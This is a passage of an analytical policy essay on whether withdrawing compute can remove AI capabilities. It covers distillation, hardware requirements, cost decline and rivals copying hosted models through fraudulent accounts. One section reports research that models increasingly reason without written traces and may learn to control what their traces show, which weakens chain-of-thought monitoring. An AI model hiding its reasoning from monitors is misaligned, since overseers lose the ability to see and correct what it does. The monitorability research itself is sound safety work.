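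An intelligence service with skilled hackers would lose less if the compute were withdrawn. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the December discovery and said it would remain a matter of national security. The organisations best able to use a stored weakness like that are therefore probably among those that least need AI to carry out the attack.

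## How expensive reasoning is trained back into weights

Someone who expects to lose access to a model can save its outputs and use them to train another model that costs less to serve. Developers have a commercial reason to do this even when nobody is threatening a cutoff. By the time a government acts, some of the ability it wants to withdraw may no longer need much compute.

### From many attempts to one

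The process alternates between amplification and distillation:

1. The developer gives a model a set of problems and far more serving-time compute than usual, for example by having it try each problem 64 times.
2. The developer saves the answers, or the reasoning traces that led to them.
3. A program checks each result, perhaps by running the code or comparing the answer with a known one, and discards the failures.
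4. The developer trains a student on the results that passed. The student may be a smaller model or the original model itself.
5. The developer amplifies the student and starts again.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts. If it makes 64 independent attempts at each problem, it solves 96% of the problems at least once. A student model that learned perfectly from those correct solutions would solve 96% of the problems on its first attempt.

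Repeating the cycle of attempting problems and training on the successes lets a model solve harder ones. If the model succeeds in only 0.1% of its attempts, 64 attempts at each problem will solve about 6% of the problems, which leaves little to train on. If training on easier problems raises the success rate to 1%, 64 attempts at each will solve about 47%.

Training expensive reasoning back into weights, like serving-time compute in general, works best on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. For other work, Ord suggested in a February 2025 essay generating many essays, editing them over several rounds and keeping only the best. This requires a judge who can recognise good work, and a model trained on a poor judge's choices may learn the judge's mistakes.

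Leading companies already seem to use some version of this. Ord cites reports that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, its earlier reasoning model.

### The training objective

Training needs a number that falls as the student becomes more like its teacher. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, give the standard one, which in slightly simplified notation is

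L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log Pθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is a problem, y is the text the teacher wrote in response, and yₜ is the t-th token of that text. Pθ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the problem and the earlier tokens. The formula adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities over the text, and E averages the result over many problems and texts. A token to which the student assigns a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, while one at 99% adds only 0.01. Training adjusts θ to make the total smaller.

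*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the check by multiplying each text's contribution by 1 if the text passed and 0 if it failed. The 63 failed attempts at a problem then have no effect on the student. The developer uses compute to generate them once, and nobody who uses the student has to generate them again.

In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, which Yin and colleagues measure at each token as

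D = Σ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) )

where q(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token w. D is zero when they agree exactly. This teaches the student more per token, because it learns how likely the teacher thought every alternative was.

Whether a cutoff can stop this training depends on the method. The standard method needs only a saved file of traces, so training can continue without access to the teacher. On-policy distillation needs a working teacher throughout, so a developer who relies on another company's hosted model would have to stop when access ended. Some researchers avoid this dependence through self-distillation, which uses a copy of the student as the teacher and shows it the correct answer. Only someone who controls the developer's own chips could interrupt self-distillation.

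### AlphaGo Zero

The best evidence that repeated amplification and distillation can work comes from the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, first studied thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself (DeepMind, 2017).

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how. A neural network looked at a position and produced a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of who would win. Before each move in training, a search program followed 1,600 lines of play, using the network to judge the positions it reached and spending more time on promising moves. The search usually chose much better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

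l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it. The middle term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's, π. This is the distillation objective again, with moves in place of tokens. The last term keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't memorise its training games. A better network guided a better search, which produced better moves for the next round of training.

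After 40 days and 29 million games, the researchers held a tournament in which each program had five seconds a move. They also entered AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, so it played whichever move it rated most likely.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat leading professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
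| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. By the standard rating formula, the network alone would win about 37 games in 100 against AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics chips. Two years after AlphaGo Fan's victory, a single calculation per move provided most of the ability that had required search. Ord describes a rating of 3,055 as roughly that of a human professional.

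Search still added another 2,130 Elo points. The Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program, although that estimate is rough because the gap is so wide. Against AlphaGo Lee, the network would win about 2 games in 100. A cutoff that removed the search would therefore have eliminated more than 99.9% of the compute per move, but reduced the best Go player in the world only to the level of a good professional.

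The gap remained after about 1,160 rounds of training, based on 29 million games and the figure of 25,000 games per round in Ord's February 2025 essay. (The essay gives 1,960 rounds because it uses the number of games from an earlier three-day run and makes an arithmetic error.) By the end, according to the essay, the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what the search would choose. This is perhaps unsurprising, since some positions can be understood only by working through the moves.

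Go is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play an unlimited number of games. A developer who wants to distil skill at running a company, or even at attacking an unfamiliar network, can't generate practice as easily or score it as perfectly.

### Learning the answer or learning to reason

For language models, "distillation" covers two kinds of training, with very different consequences if serving-time compute is cut off. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) mentions both. Researchers can compress slow reasoning into quick answers by training a student to go straight from the problem to the final answer, so that it no longer needs the compute for long reasoning. Or they can train it on the teacher's long reasoning traces, which teaches a small model to improve its answers by reasoning for longer, but it still needs that compute to do so.

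To see how much the choice matters for a single task, suppose the teacher uses 100 billion weights for each token (its active weights) and makes 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, while the student has 32 billion weights. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, so the task requires the following amounts of compute.

| System | Tokens for each task | FLOP for each task | Share of the teacher's cost |
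|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 64 attempts | 640,000 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 100% |
| Student trained on traces, one attempt | 10,000 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 0.5% |
| Student trained on answers | 100 | 6.4 × 10^12 | 0.005% |

If the students were as good as the teacher, a user who lost 99% of their compute could switch to the student trained on traces and still do twice as many tasks as before. A throttle would have to be far more severe to have any effect, and it would be nearly useless against the student trained on answers. Real students are usually worse than their amplified teachers, so these figures are the most that distillation could save.

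Most of the well-known language-model examples use traces. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a family of smaller open-weight models trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. At about the same time, Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1, a small model that could also use extra compute at serving time through a technique called budget forcing. As Yin and colleagues describe it, when the model tries to finish early, a cue makes it continue until it has used a set number of tokens. Both projects made the ability to reason at length easier to obtain, but the models still have to do that reasoning at serving time.

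Student models can pick up the habit of long reasoning even when it is supposed to be off. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace, and a non-thinking mode, in which they don't. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a method in which a teacher in thinking mode trained a student in non-thinking mode, and found that much of the student's improvement came from picking up the teacher's thinking-mode behaviour. To throttle such a student, an authority would have to limit its tokens or its chips, because banning the thinking mode would achieve very little.

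Yin and colleagues tested repeated self-distillation on 14,717 mathematics problems. In each round, the student wrote a solution, and a teacher, which was a copy of the same model that could see the correct answer, supplied the probabilities for each token. The student also tried to shorten its solution without seeing the answer, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites that were shorter and still correct. The improved student then served as both student and teacher in the next round.

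With this method, the eight-billion-weight Qwen3-8B scored 66% on four sets of competition problems. It scored 30% with an otherwise similar method that kept the original model as the teacher throughout. Much of the difference seems to come from how readily the model reconsiders. At the end of a wrong solution, the fixed teacher gave stopping a 94.5% probability, even though it had been given the right answer. Where the student had begun to reconsider with a word such as "Wait", the fixed teacher gave that word only a 22% probability. A teacher that improved along with the student became much more likely to reconsider and much less likely to stop.

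So the training had built into the weights a habit that uses serving-time compute. Under the lowest limit tested, about 8,000 tokens per response, the method scored only 35%. If that figure is for the same eight-billion-weight model, as it appears to be, the token limit removed almost half of its score. The model still beat the fixed-teacher version by 6.6 points when the researchers made that version write for as long as the same limit allowed. Some ability had therefore moved into the weights, but much of the benefit appeared only when the student could write longer responses.

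The shorter rewrites reduced response length by only 7.8% and left accuracy about the same. A developer could presumably push harder for brevity and lose some accuracy, but compressing long reasoning into short answers looks much harder than teaching a model to reason at length.

### Where distillation stalls

A student model may learn the problems it trained on without learning how to solve others. Adhinarta and colleagues found this when they re-examined a self-distillation method for programming. The original researchers had tested their model on the same problems it had trained on, changing only some of the tests its programs had to pass. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems in half, trained three models on one half and tested them on both. They also trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the successful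 attempts more likely. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

| Model | Self-distillation, familiar problems with new tests | Self-distillation, unseen problems | Reinforcement learning, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

For someone preparing for a cutoff, a gain on familiar problems is little more useful than a saved list of answers. The small gains from reinforcement learning are more useful because they carry over to new problems. Reinforcement learning also builds the benefits of serving-time compute into the weights. The model uses compute to make many attempts, a program picks out the good ones, and the developer keeps the resulting improvement.

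In science, the gains from self-distillation did carry over to new questions in the subject the model was trained on, but the training weakened the model in other areas. After training on chemistry, Qwen3-8B's chemistry score rose from 41% to 78%, while its average across three other sciences and software tool use fell by 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning raised the chemistry score less, to 69%, but did not harm performance elsewhere. Most companies would not want to sell a model with such losses, but they might not matter to an actor who wanted the model for one dangerous purpose.

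The researchers offer some reasons for the poor results. In one method, showing the teacher the correct solution barely changed the probabilities it gave, so the student learned little beyond the habit of thinking at length. They also found that self-distillation often moved the weights in the opposite direction from the changes that would have raised scores on unseen problems.

Self-distillation also made the models' solutions more alike, and repeated attempts help only if they differ. A student model that solves half of its problems on the first try, but repeats the same mistakes on the rest, gains almost nothing from another 63 tries. Distillation can therefore raise ability at low compute while reducing the gain from additional compute.

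Small models may not have room for everything a teacher can do. Without the shorter rewrites, Yin and colleagues' repeating method beat the fixed-teacher version by 35 points at eight billion weights and 37 at four billion, but by only 13 at 1.7 billion. Ord anticipated this difficulty in a February 2025 essay, warning that each new round might need a student with many more weights. He also warned that the process might level off quickly, take too long, or work only in mathematics and programming.

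These experiments used small models and short training runs. A company with a hundred thousand chips may well get further, but more compute alone doesn't guarantee success. Ord notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, around 10^26 FLOP, without an obvious leap in performance. He calls this evidence inconclusive, and later results in mathematics suggest that other companies have used their compute better.

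### Solving problems without written steps

Newer models need less written reasoning for the same problem. AISI measured this by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write out any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that take about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

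AISI was interested because people and other models read reasoning traces to find out what an agent is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

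The same change makes a throttle less effective, because a throttled model can still do whatever it can do in a short answer. For GPT-6 Astra, that includes problems on which its predecessors would have needed a long trace. In mathematics, at least, the ability that remains under a throttle has risen sharply.

Distillation does not account for all of this. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better pre-training and some architectural changes also make models better at solving problems without written steps. They measured the quality of pre-training by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token in a text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could instead make models better at controlling what they write in their traces.

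Further supporting evidence on pre-training comes from *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects results from several sources. It finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without written reasoning. Ability may therefore move into the weights as a by-product of ordinary progress, even at a company that never distils anything. Distillation could still contribute indirectly, because developers can add an amplified model's best outputs to the next model's pre-training data.

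A model that doesn't write out its reasoning may also be using more compute than it appears to. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through the same layers several times. If so, some of the reasoning that older models wrote down may now happen in these repeated passes, which use more compute per token. A limit on tokens would not count that extra compute, though a limit on chips would still constrain it. The published results don't show how much of Astra's improvement comes from looping and how much from better weights, so the jump from six minutes to 40 probably overstates the ability that would survive a severe cut in chips.

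### How much compute the process takes

The student is surprisingly cheap to train. The rough formula for lifetime compute in the opening section left out two constants. A model needs about two FLOP for each active weight to produce a token, one to multiply and one to add. Training needs about six for each token, because the developer must also work out how to change every weight. Training a student with 32 billion weights on four billion tokens therefore takes about

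6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Producing those four billion tokens costs far more. If the teacher has 100 billion active weights and makes 64 attempts for every one that the developer keeps, it must write 256 billion tokens:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 64 × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 67 times the compute used to train the student. Nearly all of the difference comes from amplification. With only one attempt at each problem, the teacher's share would fall to 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about the same as the student's. The estimate leaves out the compute used for checking, which is small when a program can do the checking and could be large when another model has to.

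Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and a quarter as many when it generates text one token at a time, which are plausible rates for an Nvidia H100. At those rates, a developer with 64 chips could train the student in about eight hours but would need three months to produce the data. With 1,000 chips, producing the data would take six days.

A cutoff can therefore come just hours too late. At about four characters a token, the training data would fill 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who had saved it before the cutoff could still train the student on a small group of rented chips. Losing the teacher would prevent further rounds, so the student would stay at whatever level the last round of data allowed. That limit could matter a great deal if most of the improvement was still to come, but hardly at all if progress had already levelled off.

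Much of this distillation will already have happened before any crisis, because a popular service can quickly recover the compute it takes. If each trace is 10,000 tokens long, four billion tokens make 400,000 solved problems. Compared with using the amplified teacher every time, the student saves as much compute as it took to make after roughly 400,000 further tasks. A popular service may handle that many in a day. Somebody with a single task would never recover the compute, and would distil only out of fear of losing the teacher.

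An outside inspector would have trouble spotting the process. One full round takes about 0.5% of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and ten rounds would take about 5%. The part that looks like training occupies a few dozen chips for a working day. The part that uses the most compute looks like ordinary serving because a model is answering requests, which the operator can spread over many sites. This part runs to 256 billion tokens, slightly fewer than the entire project in which OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

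A provider might notice a customer who submitted hundreds of thousands of problems 64 times each, though a rival company could split the requests among many accounts. When a company distils its own model, only its staff could notice. If a treaty limit on post-training counted only the compute used to change the weights, it would cover the eight hours on 64 chips but not the six days on 1,000 chips.

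## Copied models and chips beyond the reach of a cutoff

A company can distil a rival's hosted model as well as its own. It can open customer accounts with the rival and save the model's answers to train on. If the provider later ends access, the company keeps the answers and any model it has trained on them. Outsiders also keep the open-weight models they have downloaded, and any chips they own in countries where a cutoff order has no legal force.

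### Distillation from a rival's model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is about 40 times the 400,000 solved problems that the student model in the previous section's example needed, although many exchanges may have been much shorter than a full solution.

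Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so all three companies were in effect cut off from the start. They got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and released a new model before it ended. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. A company that can react this quickly would waste little of a notice period before a cutoff.

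The campaigns grew after Anthropic made them public, though some of the growth may only reflect better detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July and nearly 3 million a day at its peak. At that peak rate, a laboratory with one day's notice of a cutoff could save seven times as many exchanges as the student model in the example needed.

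A company can obtain a model's outputs without its own access to the model. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The owners of these stockpiled outputs can keep copying and selling them after the provider shuts the model down.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers could use. It could have missed some attempts, but the finding suggests that restricting a model's release protects it much better than closing accounts one by one.

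### How much progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the use of false identities and to competitors copying Claude without permission. Many people had little sympathy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators pointing to Anthropic's own record, which includes a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't affect how much capability the Chinese companies obtained.

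The best evidence from outside the American companies is a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion weights. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

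Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, as AsiaOne notes, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. The law on the campaigns Anthropic describes is less settled. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets, and argues that prosecutors would have a better case against the use of fraudulent credentials.

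Informed sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models, and each side has an interest in the answer it gives. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

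The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, disproves the idea that Chinese progress depends on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to much more post-training compute, mainly for reinforcement learning. But Anthropic traced more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on material it had saved before the defences improved, so the model doesn't settle the question.

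If Chinese progress comes mainly from distilling American models, withdrawing those models would also slow the development of their Chinese substitutes. If distillation is only a minor cause, the substitutes would keep improving at nearly the same pace.

### Slowing the leak

Hiding a model's reasoning traces from its customers makes distillation harder but has not prevented it. Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that belong to one organisation, blocks requests it recognises as part of a distillation campaign, and can require suspicious customers to prove who they are.

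These defences can protect a single model. Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought were less well protected. Similarly, Moonshot seems to have begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Cutting off one company's models would probably likewise move distillation to other companies' least protected models.

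Still, switching to another teacher model takes time, and there are signs of delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay.

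The US has also tried to limit Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in other countries. The companies had been renting these chips, which let them use the chips without importing them. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies US chips to a data centre abroad needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Cornelißen also relays a report that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in the development of Kimi K3.

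One of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

All of this comes from unnamed people, and someone close to a company that has missed a deadline may prefer to blame outside causes. Moonshot's estimate is also for a total loss, but the rule has a threshold, and Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

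The delays affect only future models. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two weeks before the rule took effect, and every downloaded copy works as well as it did then. If Kimi K4 comes six months late, people who have K3.1 Pro will keep what they have but wait longer for a better model.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If every hosted model disappeared, users would have to fall back on the best open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, it finds the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as well on a common index and counts the days since that model's release. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

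CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a similar comparison in April when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across a range of tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises estimates for both hacking and general ability.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
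|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models since January | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Some of the difference between these figures probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimates may be more accurate.

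An average also hides large differences between tasks. In June, Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything that Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5. But in July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that its successor, K3, was well below the newest hosted models at hacking and could not complete the hardest levels of an exploit development test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason, which would make sense if a student model learns its teacher's common skills more easily than its rarest ones. Withdrawing the hosted models would therefore remove little capability for ordinary tasks but a good deal for extremely hard ones. K3's safeguards did not block any of the hacking work in the tests.

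These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a cutoff ended customers' access but let the laboratories keep running, laboratory staff would be further ahead of everyone else than the table suggests.

The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If Moonshot published a new leading model every six months, each about two months behind at release, the gap would range from two to eight months and average five. With a year between releases, it would range from two to 14 months and average eight. Losing its overseas chips would therefore add about three months to the average gap, provided that no other company released a better open-weight model in the meantime and that Moonshot's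 models were no further behind at release. The first condition looks doubtful, because Amazon, an American company, published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Copies of Ergo are as hard to recall as copies of Moonshot's models.

### What hardware the best ones need

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has three trillion weights. In a common compressed format, each weight takes up half a byte, so the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, and a computer has to keep all of it in fast memory to run it efficiently. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 19 of them could just hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips. One server of eight newer Nvidia B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would be enough.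 At one byte per weight, which loses less accuracy, the weights need twice as much memory.

This is far more than most people have at home but not much for a company. In late November a B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent, according to The Business Times, so a server of eight would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. One server can handle many requests at once, so a single copy of the model can support a team of agents.

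A cloud company could cut off someone who rents that server but not someone who owns one, and the November rule wouldn't stop either of them. The rule limits training the next model much more than using the current one. A foreign data centre could give Chinese customers 750 H100s without passing the threshold, enough to hold about 31 copies of K3.1 Pro at 24 chips each.

No US order can switch off the chips inside China, which has far more than three servers' worth. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and the Chinese share at 14%. Some of China's chips are American ones that arrived despite the export controls. A senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's fastest chips.

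Weaker models need much less hardware. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could run on a single H100 and its smaller version on a consumer graphics card (quoted in Willison, 2025). In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a gaming computer will be able to do what K3.1 Pro does today by the end of 2027. But the estimate is old, and the leading models have since become much larger and do much longer jobs.

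GLM-5.4, Z.ai's stopgap for the delayed GLM-5.5, supports the same conclusion. It has 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A 750-billion-weight model needs about 375 gigabytes in the compressed format and would fit on one server of eight H100s. If Z.ai's statement is accurate, a little over a year of such progress would let a small office run a model with this level of ability.

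### How fast costs fall

How long control of chips can hold back an ability depends on how quickly the ability becomes cheaper. AISI's July comparison gives the most useful recent prices, because it compares models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. The price fell by a factor of 2.5 in four months, and would fall by a factor of about 15 in a year if that rate continued.

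The cost fell far more steeply in the other pair. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 9,000 in a year, which is not credible. Most of the drop must come from the difference between an expensive supplier and a very cheap one, a kind of saving that is available only once.

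The same objection applies more weakly to GLM-5.2. These are advertised prices from competing companies, and a low price may mean a small profit margin or a subsidy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, too, costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5, although it scored only slightly lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Someone who has lost access to hosted services can't pay the advertised price anyway and has to find chips. But the tasks that both models always solve are easier, and costs may fall faster on tasks that an older model could complete only after many attempts.

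A factor of 10 a year is a reasonable round figure, close to what Wiblin suggested to Ord, but the true rate could easily be 3 or 15.

Export controls may make chips cheaper to rent for people they don't target. The rent for a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If lost Chinese business caused the fall, the controls have slightly lowered costs for everyone else, including anyone who wants to run a copied model.

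### How long control of chips helps

Suppose a dangerous task needs M times as much compute as an actor can get, and the cost of doing the task falls by a factor of f each year. After t years the task needs M/fᵗ times what the actor has. The actor can do it when that ratio reaches one, so fᵗ = M, and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(M) / ln(f)

If a task costs $1 million and an actor can spend $1,000, M is 1,000. If f is 10, t is three years. The table gives the waiting time in years for other values.

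| Need divided by means (M) | Cost falls 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 15 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 4 | 3.4 |

Each tenfold increase in M adds the same number of years, so even an enormous advantage in chips delays an actor for only a fairly short time. If the compute needed for a task falls tenfold a year, an authority that wanted to hold back the ability for ten years would have to keep an actor's compute at one ten-billionth of what the task required at the start.

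For some tasks M is already below one. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. Many criminals can afford that, so by the time formula they have no wait. The useful response is to shorten the period between publishing a fix and delivering it.

M is also small between large countries. By the Federal Reserve's figures, the United States has about 5.3 times as much high-end compute as China. At f = 10, a task that needs every American chip today would be within China's reach about nine months later. According to Just Security, Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. The two numbers may be close by chance, because one is based on the quantity of compute and the other on the quality of models, but neither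 is a reason to think that a lead in chips lasts long.

Actors' means also grow. If they grow by a factor of g each year, the formula becomes t = ln(M) / (ln(f) + ln(g)). Someone who starts at M = 1,000 and doubles their chips every year waits two years and four months instead of three years.

The formula assumes that the actor wants to do the task as fast as the original developer did. An actor who accepts a slower run can start earlier and finish sooner. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. With a thousandth of the compute, the same work would take ten years if the actor began at once. The actor could instead wait three years and then finish in 88 hours. The quickest plan with a single start is to wait about 16 months, until costs have fallen by a factor of 23, and then work for about five months, which takes less than two years in total. This assumes that the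 work divides freely among machines, which an earlier section gave some reason to doubt.

The formula is more favourable to an authority that can also reduce f. Costs fall partly because chips improve and partly because models do, and an actor benefits only from the chips and models it can get. An actor that could get neither would have to rely on better software around an old model, and its f would be not much above one. No actor is that isolated while companies keep publishing weights. But if defences against distillation and limits on overseas chips halved the pace of improvement, so that costs fell tenfold in two years instead of one, f would be about 3.2 and the three-year wait would become six years. To get the same delay from control of chips alone, the authority would have to raise M from 1,000 to one million.

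The calculation covers one fixed ability. For each new ability, time is counted from when developers first reach it, and M may be very large because the first version of an ability usually takes the most compute. An authority can therefore hold back the newest abilities for a few years at a time, while older ones come to need so little compute that anybody can run them.

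## What an international agreement would need

An agreement that capped only pre-training would slow the development of new models, but it would give governments no way to withdraw what existing models can do. Developers could keep making models more capable through amplification and distillation, and nobody outside their companies would need to know where the chips were. To rely on a cutoff, governments would also need a register of chips, limits on post-training, protection for weights and restraint in publishing them. They would need rules on who may order a cutoff, on what evidence and for how long.

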